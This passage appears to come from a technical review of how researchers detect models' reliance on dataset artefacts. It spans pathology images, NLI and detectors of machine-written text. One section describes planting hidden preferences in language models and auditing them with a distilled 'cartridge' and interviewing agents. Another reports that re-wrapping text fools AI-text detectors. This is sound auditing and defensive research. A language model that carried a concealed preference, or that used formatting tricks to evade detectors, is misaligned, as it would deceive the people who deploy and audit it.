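In *Deceptive bias measurement in deep learning* (September 2026), Kheiri, Rahnamayan and Makrehchi proposed a different comparison for cases where the suspected artefact is the hospital. They used tissue images from the Cancer Genome Atlas (TCGA), a public collection to which many medical centres contributed. The task was to distinguish two kinds of lung cancer, adenocarcinoma and squamous cell carcinoma.

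They choose one centre as the target and train the same network twice. The first version trains on no images from that centre. The second also trains on the centre's images of one cancer but not of the other. They then test both versions on images of both cancers from the target centre and compute

Deceptive Signal = (change in error rate for the left-out cancer) − (change in error rate for the included cancer)

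Each change is the second version's error rate minus the first's. The result can range from −2 to 2, and a value near 0 means the extra images changed the error rates for both cancers by about the same amount.

In the worked example, the target is a centre called Asterand. Without any Asterand images in training, the network misclassified 48 of 256 adenocarcinomas and 149 of 257 squamous cell carcinomas. With Asterand's squamous cell images added, it misclassified 198 of the adenocarcinomas and 2 of the squamous cell carcinomas. The error rate rose from 0.19 to 0.77 for the left-out cancer and fell from 0.58 to 0.01 for the included one, so the signal is about 1.15.

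Adding images from Asterand quadrupled the network's errors on adenocarcinomas from Asterand's other patients, although more images from the same hospital should have helped, or at least done no harm. The most natural explanation is that the network learned to recognise Asterand's images, perhaps by their staining or scanner, and classified them all as squamous carcinomas.

Kheiri and colleagues tested three networks with data from three to five centres and averaged each result over five random starts. The error rate for the left-out cancer rose by 7 to 57 percentage points across all 30 combinations of network, target and left-out cancer.

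However, the experiment itself creates the link between centre and diagnosis, because every Asterand image in the second training set shows the same cancer. The experiment shows that a network will readily learn a centre's appearance when it predicts the label, but that appearance is much less useful to a network trained on both cancers from every centre. The centre is usable, in the sense applied to view markers on mammograms, but nobody has tested whether a standard network uses it. Kheiri and colleagues go beyond this evidence when they suggest that a model's accuracy at a given site is largely an artefact of site bias.

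The signal also includes effects unrelated to shortcuts. About half of the 1.15 comes from the improvement on squamous carcinomas, and some of that is legitimate, because examples from a centre help a network recognise the same cancer there. The extra squamous images may also have made the network favour that diagnosis at every centre. Tests at other centres would reveal this, but all the tests used images from the target centre. A useful control would add the same number of squamous images from a different centre.

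One published signal is probably a mistake. The paper gives 1.15 for the network ResNet50V2 with Asterand as the target, but the error rates printed beside it yield 0.37. The value 1.15 matches the worked example, which used another network, EfficientNet, so it may have been copied into the wrong table. The paper describes the signals as often exceeding 1.0, but only two of the 30 do, including this one. The names of the two cancers also appear to be swapped between the worked example and the summary table. None of this affects the finding that errors on the left-out cancer rise.

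The first version of the network is a reference trained without data from the target centre. The second is a biased model of the kind researchers make by amplifying an artefact in the training data. Turning the experiment into a paired test would require adding the standard network, trained on all the data, and checking whether its errors at the target centre resemble those of the biased model.

### Tumour grade as the simple model

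Some networks predict from a tissue image whether a tumour has a certain mutation or other biomarker, which would otherwise require a laboratory test. In *Confounding factors and biases abound when predicting molecular biomarkers from histological images* (March 2026), Dawood, Branson and colleagues examined how far such predictions depend on other properties of the tumour. They used more than 8,000 patient samples of breast, colorectal, lung and endometrial cancer, according to *AI Cancer Tools Risk “Shortcut Learning”*, press material reprinted by Technology Networks.

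The simplest comparison is between the networks and the tumour's grade, which a pathologist assigns by looking at the tissue. For certain biomarkers, the networks scored just over 80% for accuracy, and grade alone scored about 75%. These rounded figures come from a University of Warwick press release, *AI cancer tools risk shortcut learning*, which does not specify the biomarkers or the exact measure.

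The network's score of 80% looks much less impressive when grade, a single entry in the pathologist's report, scores 75%. But the two scores do not measure how much the network depends on grade. One could test this by combining the two predictions, as the hip-fracture researchers did with hospital records.

Dawood and colleagues instead tested the networks within groups of similar patients, such as those with high-grade breast cancers, and accuracy fell substantially. To explain why, they give the example of mutations in the BRAF gene, which often occur in tumours with microsatellite instability (MSI), a sign of faulty DNA repair. A network may learn to recognise MSI and report a BRAF mutation whenever it finds MSI.

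A hypothetical example shows how large the effect can be. Suppose that 200 of 1,000 tumours have MSI and half of these have a BRAF mutation, compared with 5% of the other 800. A network that detects MSI perfectly and predicts BRAF mutations from that alone has an AUC of 0.80 over all the tumours. Within each group, it gives every tumour the same score, so its AUC is 0.5, no better than guessing.

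Lower accuracy within a group does not always indicate a shortcut. A mutation that makes tissue look more abnormal also raises the tumour's grade, so comparing only tumours of the same grade removes part of the mutation's own visible effect. The link between BRAF and MSI is biological, not an accident of data collection, so it is not a dataset artefact as defined at the start. The practical risk is similar, however, because the network will be wrong about patients who have one without the other.

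The study is more convincing about the data than about any single network. It mainly found that biomarkers and other tumour properties depend strongly on one another in the training datasets, and that the networks' accuracy varies a lot with these other properties. This held across several cancers, datasets and types of model.

### Line breaks in scientific abstracts

Detectors of machine-written text get nearly perfect scores on some collections of scientific writing. Voznyuk and Grabovoy (2026), in *Measuring Artifact Reliance in Machine-Generated Text Detectors*, examined ten sets of abstracts, introductions and peer reviews with a biased model. It is a logistic regression that receives no words, only 27 surface features such as average word and sentence length and the rates of punctuation marks, capital letters and line breaks.

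They score it by macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for the two classes, human and machine. On a balanced test set, a model that always gives the same answer gets an F1 of 0.667 for that class and 0 for the other, so its macro-F1 is 0.333.

The table gives results for six of the ten sets. Normalising means replacing every run of spaces and line breaks with a single space and making quotation marks and dashes uniform. The last column shows the AUC of a model that uses only four formatting features: line breaks, repeated spaces, curly quotation marks and long dashes.

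| Test set | Surface model, original text | Surface model, normalised text | Formatting alone (AUC) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SemEval-2024, arXiv abstracts | 0.997 | 0.729 | 0.997 |
| M4, arXiv abstracts | 0.995 | 0.746 | 0.996 |
| COLING-2025, arXiv abstracts | 0.951 | 0.752 | 0.943 |
| IDMGSP, paper introductions | 0.907 | 0.888 | 0.785 |
| GPABench2, computer science abstracts | 0.940 | 0.938 | 0.547 |
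| CHEAT, computer science abstracts | 0.833 | 0.831 | 0.519 |

The scores on arXiv abstracts are high because the human abstracts kept the line breaks of their source files, typically after about 76 characters, while the language models' abstracts had none. In the SemEval-2024 set, checking only for a double space separates human from machine abstracts with 99% accuracy.

The surface model also does well on GPABench2 and CHEAT, but there it relies mainly on average word length, which Voznyuk and Grabovoy regard as a real difference between how people and language models write. A high score for a surface model therefore does not prove that there is an artefact, and one has to check which features produce the score.

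Two language models were trained on these sets to find out what detectors learn from them. RoBERTa receives line breaks and repeated spaces as input, but DeBERTa's tokeniser, the program that splits text into units, discards them. On the arXiv abstracts, RoBERTa scored between 0.995 and 0.997, while DeBERTa scored between 0.687 and 0.773, roughly the same as the surface model on normalised text.

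On the arXiv sets, the surface model beat DeBERTa and two detectors that need no training, but RoBERTa did as well as the surface model or better. The claim in the paper's abstract that the surface model beat every detector is therefore wrong. Two detectors' scores can differ by 0.2 or more on the same benchmark simply because one cannot detect the artefact.

RoBERTa's near-perfect scores did not carry over to other data. After training on any of the three arXiv sets, it scored 0.333 on each of four unrelated benchmarks, which means it gave every document the same label. Presumably it had learned to treat wrapped lines as a sign of human authorship, and the benchmarks contained too few of them.

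The paper calls these four benchmarks free of formatting differences, but they appear to include IDMGSP, in which 24% of the machine-written introductions and none of the human-written ones contain line breaks. This is the reverse of the arXiv pattern.

### Normalising the text or reweighting the examples

When Voznyuk and Grabovoy normalised the text before training on the arXiv sets, RoBERTa's average score on the four unrelated benchmarks rose from 0.333 to 0.652. The increase was 0.197 for the M4 set, 0.347 for SemEval-2024 and 0.411 for COLING-2025. Much like the gap between a standard and an ensemble-trained model, the increase estimates how far reliance on formatting had lowered the score. The estimate is cleaner here because normalising removes the line breaks completely and leaves every word in place. A score of 0.652 is still poor, so formatting was not the only reason these detectors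 failed on new data.

Averaged over all ten training sets, the benefit is much smaller. RoBERTa's score on other benchmarks rose from 0.662 to 0.692, while its score on test documents from the dataset it was trained on fell from 0.981 to 0.907. The gap between the two scores shrank by a third, but about 70% of that reduction came from the lower score on its own dataset.

They also reweighted the training examples by 1 − b_correct, with the surface model as the biased model. This worked badly on the arXiv abstracts, where the surface model gives the correct label a probability of about 0.99 for most documents, so hardly any kept much weight. The detector trained this way on the SemEval-2024 set gave every document the same label. Over all ten sets, reweighting lowered the average score to 0.836 on a detector's own data and 0.657 on other benchmarks, both below the results for normalising.

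With reweighting, scores on other benchmarks rose slightly in three cases where the surface model was informative but far from perfect. They rose from 0.733 to 0.748 for detectors trained on GPABench2 computer science abstracts, from 0.748 to 0.751 for those trained on the physics abstracts, and from 0.669 to 0.684 for those trained on IDMGSP. These gains may be due to chance, since even the averages over all ten sets varied by 0.014 to 0.018 between runs.

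On the arXiv abstracts, the surface model was thus excellent for exposing the flaw in the data but useless for training a second model.

### Re-wrapping the text

A document's line breaks can be changed without changing its words, so researchers can directly test whether a detector relies on them. Voznyuk and Grabovoy gave machine-written documents the layout of the human-written ones in the same dataset, matching their line lengths, double spaces and punctuation style. They then counted how often a detector that had recognised a document as machine-written switched to classifying it as human-written. As a control, they applied the typical layout of the machine-written documents in the same way.

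net reversals = share reversed by the human layout − share reversed by the machine layout

They tested three public detectors, none of which had trained on these benchmarks. The first was trained on HC3, a dataset of human and ChatGPT answers. OpenAI built the second to recognise GPT-2 text. The third, RADAR, was trained against a program that paraphrases text to escape detection. The table gives ranges across the three arXiv sets. The score is the probability the detector assigns to "machine", and the change in score is also net of the placebo.

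| Detector | Machine abstracts recognised at first | Net reversals | Average drop in score |
|---|---|---|---|
| HC3 | 32–44% | 42–58% | 0.20 to 0.27 |
| GPT-2 | 38–51% | 23–35% | 0.12 to 0.14 |
| RADAR | 23–33% | 5–18% | −0.02 to 0.01 |

The paper's abstract reports that re-wrapping reverses 20% to 27% of a public detector's correct decisions. That range is actually the average drop in the HC3 detector's score, and the share of reversed decisions is about twice as high. However, that share counts only the machine-written abstracts that the detector had recognised before re-wrapping, which were fewer than half. The drop in score is the safer measure because it covers all the machine-written abstracts, and by that measure the layout does not affect RADAR.

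The strongest evidence comes from IDMGSP, where the machine-written texts are the ones with line breaks. If the HC3 detector associates line breaks with human authors, the placebo should reverse more correct decisions on this dataset than the human layout does. The placebo reversed 41.8% of them, and the human layout 7.9%. A detector that was only unstable under editing would not show this pattern.

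Across the ten test sets, the surface model's score had a rank correlation of 0.94 with the HC3 detector's net reversals. Some correlation is expected because where human and machine layouts hardly differ, as in CHEAT, the real edit and the placebo are almost the same, so net reversals must be close to zero. The ten sets are also not fully independent, since six belong to one family in which later sets reuse data from earlier ones.

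The surface model's score did not predict how badly detectors trained on one set performed on the others (correlation of −0.16), so a benchmark that is easy to solve by formatting does not always produce the worst detectors.

Voznyuk and Grabovoy recommend that anyone who releases a benchmark publish the surface model's score with it. They did not run a full paired test, which would compare the surface model with the trained detectors document by document. Such a test would have added little on the arXiv sets, where RoBERTa and the surface model both make very few errors.

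### Hidden preferences in language models

The artefacts discussed so far were in a dataset that the auditor could examine, but a language model may have picked up a habit in training that the auditor doesn't know about. For example, a company might receive a chatbot that favours one brand of soft drink when asked about drinks, but otherwise behaves just like the model its supplier built it from. An auditor who doesn't think to ask about drinks will probably miss this preference.

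*Distill to Detect* (Talaei, Chinta and colleagues, 2026) describes a method for auditors who have both the suspected model and its base, the model before the additional training. The method relies on the fact that such training usually changes the model's predictions slightly on every subject, even where its text looks the same.

One could try to amplify these slight differences directly, by adding a multiple of them to the base model's log-probabilities:

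amplified prediction = softmax(log p_base + α × (log p_suspected − log p_base))

With α = 1, this is the suspected model, and a larger α exaggerates its differences from the base model. Suppose the base model gives the word "owl" a probability of 1% at some point in a text and the suspected model gives it 2%. If we treat all other words as a single alternative, α = 5 raises the probability to about 25%. But it also exaggerates all the other differences, including any that hide the preference.

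Talaei and colleagues train a small addition to the base model instead:

1. They freeze the base model and attach a cartridge, a short block of trainable numbers that the model processes much like extra text in front of the prompt.
2. They give the suspected model and the base with its cartridge the same 5,000 everyday instructions, which have nothing to do with the preference.
3. They adjust the cartridge so that the base's predictions for the next token come as close as possible to the suspected model's.
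4. They have an auditing agent, which is another language model, interview the base model with the cartridge attached.

The quantity that training makes small in step 3 is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, summed over the possible next tokens:

loss = Σ p_suspected × log(p_suspected / p_adapted)

Here p_adapted is the prediction of the base with its cartridge. The loss is zero if the two predictions are identical.

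The cartridge is too small to reproduce everything that the additional training changed. Talaei and colleagues argue that it therefore picks up the most consistent change, such as a slight pull towards "owl" in many contexts, and leaves out many small changes that hide the preference on other topics. Their argument resembles the one for using TinyBERT as a biased model.

### How often the interviews find the preference

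The researchers planted a preference for owls or for the soft drink Fanta in small language models. An agent called Petri then interviewed each model 30 times. The researchers counted an interview as a success only if Petri named the exact preference. For comparison, they replaced the cartridge with either LoRA, which adds small trainable corrections to a model's weights, or a full copy of the base model in which all the weights could change. The table gives the percentage of successful interviews.

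| Model and preference | Suspected model | Cartridge | LoRA | Full copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B, owls | 37 | 70 | 10 | 17 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, Fanta | 33 | 100 | 47 | 47 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, owls, after further training in maths | – | 93 | about 27 | about 27 |
| Qwen3 4B, owls | 12 | 40 | 7 | 23 |
| Qwen3 4B, Fanta | 8 | 47 | 7 | 3 |

The cartridge did best in every row. The 93% in the third row is 28 of 30 interviews, and it is not typical. All 30 interviews tested one model with one preference. This model is apparently a different version from the one in the first row, because its cartridge had revealed the preference in every interview before the maths training. Repeated interviews measure how reliably the agent finds the preference in that model (95% confidence interval about 79% to 98%), not what share of hidden preferences the method would find.

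Another agent, AuditBench Investigator, found the preferences less often. With the cartridge, its success rate rose from 13% to 30% for owls and from 17% to 67% for Fanta.

In another test, Talaei and colleagues planted the preferences with descriptions that never contained the words "owl" or "Fanta". The cartridge still exposed both in all 30 interviews, so it does not depend on a particular word in the planted instruction.

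A more serious gap is that they report no interviews with a model that has no planted preference. Petri was told that the model had a hidden preference and asked to identify it. An agent with such instructions may well report a preference in any model. In about a quarter of the interviews with the owl and Fanta models, Petri reported a bias in favour of nuclear energy that nobody had planted. This false result was its only finding in about 60% of those cases, or roughly 15% of all interviews with the two models.

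Talaei and colleagues knew which preference had been planted when they counted successes. A real auditor would have only the reports, and would look for a preference that recurs across them. This is easy when 28 of 30 interviews agree, but with Qwen3 fewer than half of the interviews named the planted preference. Repeating the procedure on a model with harmless additional training would show how much agreement to expect by chance.

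The explanation for why the cartridge works is also incomplete. Talaei and colleagues divide the strength of the preference in the part of the change that a small addition can retain by its strength in the whole change. The preference is amplified only if this ratio is above 1, which requires the omitted part to have been suppressing it. In the owl model, they found that the eight strongest patterns of change contained 86% of the preference but only 51% of the total variation. The preference is therefore concentrated in a few strong patterns, but a ratio of 0.86 does not show amplification.

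The method's success may depend partly on how the researchers planted the preferences. They trained the suspected model to imitate how the base model behaves when an instruction precedes the prompt, and a cartridge affects a model in nearly the same way as such an instruction. Talaei and colleagues warn that the method may be weaker for preferences that enter a model in other ways or that consist of many separate tendencies, such as a political leaning.

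Distill to Detect reverses the usual procedure. The auditor starts with two full models and no suspected artefact, and ends with a biased model. The biased model can then suggest what to test for, as a small model's errors did for NLI. The method can't reveal a preference that the base model already has, because only the difference between the two full models is distilled into the cartridge.

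## What a paired test cannot show

Like Distill to Detect, every paired test can miss some artefacts, because it can only detect reliance on something the biased model has learned. Even with a perfect biased model, the test cannot show whether a feature causes the standard model's predictions, or whether that feature is an artefact at all.

### A clean result covers one artefact

Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber (2019), in *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines*, planted artefacts in SNLI that a model with only part of the input cannot detect. In one version, they added one code word to the premise (A, C or E) and another to the hypothesis (B, D or F). Only the two together reveal the label:

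| | B in the hypothesis | D in the hypothesis | F in the hypothesis |
|---|---|---|---|
| A in the premise | entailment | neutral | contradiction |
| C in the premise | contradiction | entailment | neutral |
| E in the premise | neutral | contradiction | entailment |

Each code word appears with all three labels, so neither a hypothesis-only model nor a premise-only model can use the code to predict the label. A model that receives both sentences can learn the nine combinations of code words and get every label right without using the meaning of either sentence.

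In the most extreme version, the examples contain only the code words. If an auditor pairs a standard model trained on these examples with a hypothesis-only model, the biased model gives every label a probability of one third, so adding its log-probabilities to the standard model's changes nothing. The two models agree on a third of the examples, as expected by chance. Training another model together with the biased one is the same as ordinary training, so the accuracy gap is zero. By all these measures, the standard model appears free of artefacts, even though it has learned only artefacts.

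The biased model may miss the pattern even if it sees both sentences. A logistic regression on single words would do no better than chance, because it adds up each word's contribution and every code word is balanced across the labels. A small network that can learn combinations of words, such as TinyBERT, is more likely to find the pattern.

Feng and colleagues also looked for artefacts of this kind in the real SNLI data. A BERT classifier scored 70.10% with the hypothesis alone, 74.6% with the hypothesis and the last noun of the premise, and 88.28% with both full sentences. The 4.5 points gained from the noun amount to 15% of the examples that the hypothesis-only model got wrong. In one example, the hypothesis is "The young boy is crying" and the noun is "camera". People in SNLI captions often smile at cameras, so the model correctly predicted a contradiction.

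Feng and colleagues treat the extra noun as an artefact because they consider it useless to a person. This is only partly convincing, because in their other example the noun "train" helps the model infer that a boy with a toy train "is playing with toys", and the train is part of the reason that inference is correct. Some of the 4.5 points may therefore be legitimate.

The best remedy is to use several biased models with different inputs and sizes, and to name the specific artefact when reporting the result. A paired test can support the claim "no sign of reliance on patterns in the hypothesis", but not the broader claim "no sign of reliance on artefacts".

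### A usable artefact may go unused

A hypothesis-only model's good performance does not show that models trained on the full input ignore the premise. In *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, Srikanth and Rudinger (2022) edited the premises to test whether full-input models ignore them.

They trained RoBERTa-base on SNLI, where it scored 91% with both sentences and 70% with the hypothesis alone. They then picked test examples that either the hypothesis-only model or a simple word-counting model got right, and rewrote each premise so that the correct label changed. For example, the hypothesis "A little girl is riding her ox in a desert" contradicts the original premise, in which she is walking an ox in a green field. In the edited premise, she sits on an ox in the middle of the Sahara, so the hypothesis now follows. A model that relied only on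 the hypothesis would wrongly repeat its old answer.

The table shows the full model's accuracy on the edited pairs, with 50 pairs in each cell.

| Original label | Now entailment | Now neutral | Now contradiction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment | – | 76% | 76% |
| Neutral | 42% | – | 78% |
| Contradiction | 90% | 78% | – |

The average is 73%, while a word-counting model that received both sentences scored 16%. RoBERTa also scored about 75% on 300 edited examples from a related task, judging whether a new sentence makes a hypothesis more or less likely. These results show that RoBERTa uses the premise.

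The paper describes the model's accuracy as consistently above 70%, but the model mislabelled more than half of the pairs that changed from neutral to entailment. It may have recognised wording typical of neutral hypotheses. Its average accuracy is also 18 points below its accuracy on ordinary SNLI data. Part of that drop may come from unclear examples, since a second annotator agreed with the intended labels with a kappa of 0.78, or about 85% of the time if the labels were equally common.

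A model that uses the premise may also rely on an artefact. Model D in the earlier worked example gives half weight to the cue, yet its labels always follow the real feature. A model like D would pass the editing test whenever the new premise was clear enough to outweigh the cue. Srikanth and Rudinger accept that artefacts can lead to exploitable habits. They conclude that a strong partial-input model is an "agnostic warning sign", which shows only that the full model might be ignoring the context.

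*Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals* (2023) examined the same question on more tasks and datasets, and included models that learn a task from examples in the prompt. It found that models given the full input may still rely on patterns in one part of it, depending on the task and the data, so the question has to be settled separately for each model. A paired test is better evidence than the biased model's accuracy because it uses the standard model's own predictions, but two models can still give the same answer for different reasons.

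### Suppressing one artefact can expose another

Real datasets usually contain several artefacts, which complicates any comparison based on removing one of them. Ravichander, Stacey and Rei (2023), in *When and Why Does Bias Mitigation Work?*, built six small datasets, each with two cues. They treated one cue as known and trained BERT with a biased model that used that cue. The other cue stood for an unnoticed artefact.

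In one dataset, the task was to tell synonyms from antonyms in sentence pairs such as "What the group hate most is the sickness" and "What the group hate most is the illness". For the known cue, the researchers replaced "hate" with "like" in some entailments and with "love" in some of the other pairs. For the hidden cue, they added an opening phrase about belief, which was the same in both sentences of an entailment but differed between the two sentences of any other pair.

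The measure of reliance was how often a prediction matched the label that a cue suggested, on data where the cues were unrelated to each other and to the task. A value of 50% means the cue has no influence. Product-of-experts training lowered this figure for the known cue from between 85% and 99% to about 50% in every dataset. The table shows the results for the hidden cue, averaged over five runs.

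| Task | Predictions following the hidden cue: standard | Same, product of experts | Accuracy without either cue: standard | Same, product of experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which sequence starts with the larger number | 53.4% | 60.3% | 94.5% | 94.0% |
| Which five numbers have the larger sum | 60.6% | 62.7% | 83.0% | 80.8% |
| Whether a sum is divisible by 7, 11 or 13 | 68.7% | 99.2% | 49.9% | 50.0% |
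| Synonyms and antonyms | 75.0% | 100.0% | 67.6% | 70.1% |
| Statements with "and" and "or" | 63.7% | 74.6% | 100.0% | 93.8% |
| What a pronoun refers to | 72.7% | 100.0% | 50.2% | 50.6% |

The hidden cue gained influence in all six datasets, most where BERT could not do the task or did it poorly. Reweighting the examples had the same effect. With confidence regularisation, the cue's influence increased in only three of the six, although the paper describes the increase as consistent.

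Ensemble training can make a hidden cue decide more of a model's labels even if the model gives that cue no more weight than before. Suppose that a known cue matches the label 90% of the time and a hidden cue 80% of the time, and that the model can't learn the task itself. The standard model combines log-odds of 2.20 from the known cue and 1.39 from the hidden one, so its label always follows the known cue. In ensemble training, the biased model accounts for the known cue, so the ensemble-trained model uses only the hidden one. The hidden cue still contributes 1.39, but it now decides every label.

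The accuracy gap described earlier is hard to interpret in this situation. If only the known cue is shuffled in the test set, the standard model scores 50% and the ensemble-trained one 80%. The 30-point gap correctly shows that relying on the known cue lowered accuracy, but the ensemble-trained model has learned no more about the task than the standard one. If both cues are shuffled, both models score 50% and the gap is zero, although the standard model still relies heavily on the known cue.

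The gap can also vanish when there is no hidden cue. Ravichander and colleagues trained BERT on the divisibility task with only the known cue in the data. The standard model followed the cue in 98% of cases. It scored 50.10% on examples without the cue, and the ensemble-trained model scored 50.15%. Ignoring an artefact doesn't help a model that can't learn the task, so a zero gap is uninformative unless the ensemble-trained model does better than chance.

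*A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* (Li, Evtimov and colleagues, 2023) reports similar trade-offs in photographs. Its UrbanCars dataset shows city cars and country cars, each with a background and an object such as a fire hydrant or a cow. In training, the background and the object each match the type of car 95% of the time. Only 0.25% of the training images have neither cue matching the car, so a network can do well in training without learning to handle that case.

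They also found an artefact in ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. Many training images of cardboard boxes carry a watermark in Chinese characters. When they put a similar watermark on all the test images, ResNet-50's overall accuracy fell from 76.1% to 49.4%, while its accuracy on boxes rose by 40 points. Someone had to notice the watermark before anyone could build a biased model for it.

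Their main conclusion is that methods for reducing reliance on one cue often increase reliance on others. The watermark results illustrate how hard this is to measure. When the watermark was added, a ResNet-50 trained on images with altered textures gained 52 points on boxes, compared with 40 for the ordinary network, which suggests that it relied more on the watermark. But its overall accuracy fell by 17.3 points, compared with 26.7 for the ordinary network, which suggests the opposite. ImageNet has only 50 test images of boxes, so the difference between 40 and 52 points is six images.

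### Several cues in language models

Language models not trained on a particular NLI dataset can still follow its usual cues. *Large Language Models Are Still Misled by Simple Bias Ensembles* (Sun, Kan and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5.1 on 3,000 MNLI pairs whose sentences were very similar in meaning and 3,000 whose sentences were dissimilar. Each set had equal numbers of the three labels.

| Sentence pairs | Answered "entailment" | Answered "neutral" | Answered "contradiction" |
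|---|---|---|---|
| Similar in meaning | 40.7% | 24.0% | 35.2% |
| Dissimilar in meaning | 24.7% | 44.0% | 31.3% |
| Correct labels in both sets | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% |

A model that made no mistakes would match the last row. The shift between the two sets is too large to be due to chance, but it does not prove that similarity itself causes the answers, because neutral pairs with very similar sentences are unusual and may be harder to tell from entailments.

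The researchers then wrote 6,000 examples that each contain five cues for entailment. The hypothesis is shorter than the premise, shares most of its words, is similar in meaning, contains a word such as "probably", and uses "he" for someone in a mostly male occupation. With step-by-step reasoning, GPT-5.1's score rose from 70.7% to 87.9% on examples with three of the cues, but only from 55.8% to 57.1% on those with all five. On the five-cue examples, Claude Opus 4.7 scored 61.1% without reasoning and 63.4% with it.

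These scores probably exaggerate the effect of adding cues, because the neutral labels are debatable. In one example, a constable named Alex patrols the city, and the hypothesis is that "he" probably patrols the city. Sun and colleagues count this as neutral because Alex could be a woman, but many readers would take "he" to mean Alex. A model that read the sentences this way and made no other mistakes would score 66.7%. But the models also made many errors on contradictions, so the disputed labels don't fully explain the scores.

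Cues can also point in opposite directions. On pairs with high similarity (a cue for entailment) and few shared words (a cue for neutral), Gemma 3 27B scored 74.3%. It scored 73.6% on pairs with only the first cue and 71.5% on pairs with only the second. This suggests that the cues partly cancel, although the 0.7-point difference is within the margin of error. Where cues cancel, a model can rely on both and still give few wrong answers, so an auditor who counts errors may miss that reliance.

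### Testing several artefacts together

The obvious response is to include every known artefact in the same test. Dwivedi, Kumar and Kurmi, in *Multi-Attribute Bias Mitigation via Representation Learning*, took this approach to training in 2025. Their method has two stages:

1. They train a separate encoder to recognise each known artefact and add its features to those of the main network. The encoders whose features most resemble the main network's get the most weight. The classifier learns from the sum.
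2. They remove the encoders from the prediction and train the main network a little longer, with a penalty if its loss is sensitive to changes in the directions that the encoders identified.

They tested it on digits with two artefacts, the colour of the digit and the colour of the background. When both colours matched the digit in 99% of the training images, an ordinary network scored 25.5% on unbiased test data, the best earlier method scored 69.5% and theirs scored 74.6%. They also tested it on photographs, where the task was to recognise a person's gender and one of the artefacts was kitchen objects. Accuracy on bias-conflicting examples rose from 67.36% to 82.35%. The paper claims that its method beat every other method on these photographs, but another method scored 83.05% on the same examples.

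The method needs labels for every artefact during training, as Dwivedi and colleagues acknowledge, so it can't protect against an artefact nobody has thought of.

For measurement, the equivalent is to extend the regression used earlier for combining two models:

log-odds of the label = v × s + w₁ × b₁ + w₂ × b₂

Here *s* comes from the standard model, and b₁ and b₂ come from biased models for two different artefacts. Each weight then describes one artefact while allowing for the other. If the two artefacts nearly always occur together, the data can't separate their effects and the weights will be unreliable.

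### Correlation and intervention

A paired test cannot distinguish between cues that always occur together in the dataset. Suppose a particular marker appears in the corner of every X-ray from one scanner and no others. A network that uses the marker and one that uses the scanner's image noise will make the same predictions on every X-ray in the collection, so nothing calculated from those predictions can show which cue a network uses. Finding out requires images that the collection lacks, such as the same X-rays with the marker erased.

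An intervention creates such examples. If one changes only the cue and the prediction changes, the cue must have caused the change. Ravuru and Srivastava (2026), in *UNMASK*, automated this for text classifiers and tested it on BERT and RoBERTa trained on MNLI:

1. A language model reads 5,000 training examples without their labels and proposes surface patterns, each written as a short piece of code that can check any example for the pattern.
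2. Statistical tests keep patterns that are associated with a label in two separate parts of the data. For MNLI, this and the removal of duplicates reduced 625 proposals to 10.
3. A screen looks at examples where the pattern is present but the correct label is not the one it suggests. It checks whether the classifier predicts the suggested label more often there than in examples without the pattern.
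4. For patterns that pass, a language model rewrites examples to remove the pattern while keeping the correct label. The code confirms that the pattern is gone, and another language model checks the label.
5. The researchers measure how much the probability of the suggested label changes.

The screen is a simple paired test that uses a single rule as the biased model. The edit also measures how much the classifier's probability changes when the negation word is removed but the correct label stays the same. For instance, "The shop is never open" and "The shop is always closed" both contradict "The shop opens at nine every day", but only the first has a negation word. If replacing the first with the second lowered the classifier's probability of contradiction from 95% to 80%, the effect would be −15 percentage points.

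All ten patterns passed the screen for both classifiers, but the edits confirmed only nine for BERT and six for RoBERTa. The table shows five of the patterns. The odds ratio compares the odds of the suggested label in the data with and without the pattern. The changes in probability appear to be for BERT.

| Pattern | Suggested label | Odds ratio | Change after removal (points) | Confirmed for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
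| More than two shared words | Entailment | 3.49 | −15.0 | Both |
| Negation word in the hypothesis | Contradiction | 2.86 | −7.9 | Both |
| Opposite absolute words, such as "all" and "none" | Contradiction | 8.05 | −10.1 | BERT |
| "There", "is", "are" or "was" in the premise, "no" or "none" in the hypothesis | Contradiction | 5.39 | −6.8 | BERT |
| "Always", "all" or "every" in the premise, "never", "none" or "no" in the hypothesis | Contradiction | 10.01 | −7.4 | Neither |

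RoBERTa made the errors that three of the contradiction patterns predict, but removing those patterns changed its probabilities by less than 3 points, so something else about these examples probably caused the errors. A paired test alone would have indicated that RoBERTa relied on all three patterns.

The last row is less informative than the paper suggests. Ravuru and Srivastava cite it as proof that a classifier may ignore a pattern with a high odds ratio, but this pattern's effect of −7.4 points is larger than the −6.8 they accepted for another pattern. The pattern occurs in only 1% of contradictions, so there were probably too few examples for a statistically significant result.

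Editing the examples also has weaknesses. If an example contains several of the patterns, the language model removes them together, so the measured effect is an upper limit for each one. In a check of 100 edited examples, 6 no longer had the correct label. Rewriting a sentence also changes its style and length, and removing shared words from an entailment may make it harder to recognise. A placebo edit, like the one Voznyuk and Grabovoy used for line breaks, would show how much of the measured effect comes from rewriting in general.

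### When the input cannot be edited

Some suspected artefacts don't correspond to any part of the input that one could edit. Ravuru and Srivastava note that their method can't handle topic, style or other properties that are too diffuse to define with a simple rule. Images pose a similar problem. In an X-ray, a patient's age affects the bones, heart and lungs, which the disease may also affect. Software could generate an older-looking version, but it might alter signs of the disease or leave traces that the classifier reacts to. Editing also requires access to the classifier, whereas an auditor can run most paired tests on stored predictions.

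In these cases a paired test may be the best available evidence, and selecting examples carefully can make up for some of its limitations. The hip-fracture researchers did this by matching patients with similar records. Matching rules out more explanations than agreement between two models would, but the matched patients may still have differed from the rest in some way that nobody recorded.

When editing is possible but expensive, it makes sense to run the paired test first and edit only the examples that contain the artefacts it flags. The risk is that the biased model misses an artefact and the examples containing it are never edited.

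### Artefact or legitimate cue

An intervention can show that a model depends on a feature, but not that the feature is an artefact. When Ravuru and Srivastava applied their method to a classifier of toxic comments, removing insults such as "idiot" and "stupid" had the largest effect, lowering BERT's probability of "toxic" by 66.8 points. Their method treats insults as a spurious pattern because insults predict the label, but insults are a large part of what makes a comment toxic.

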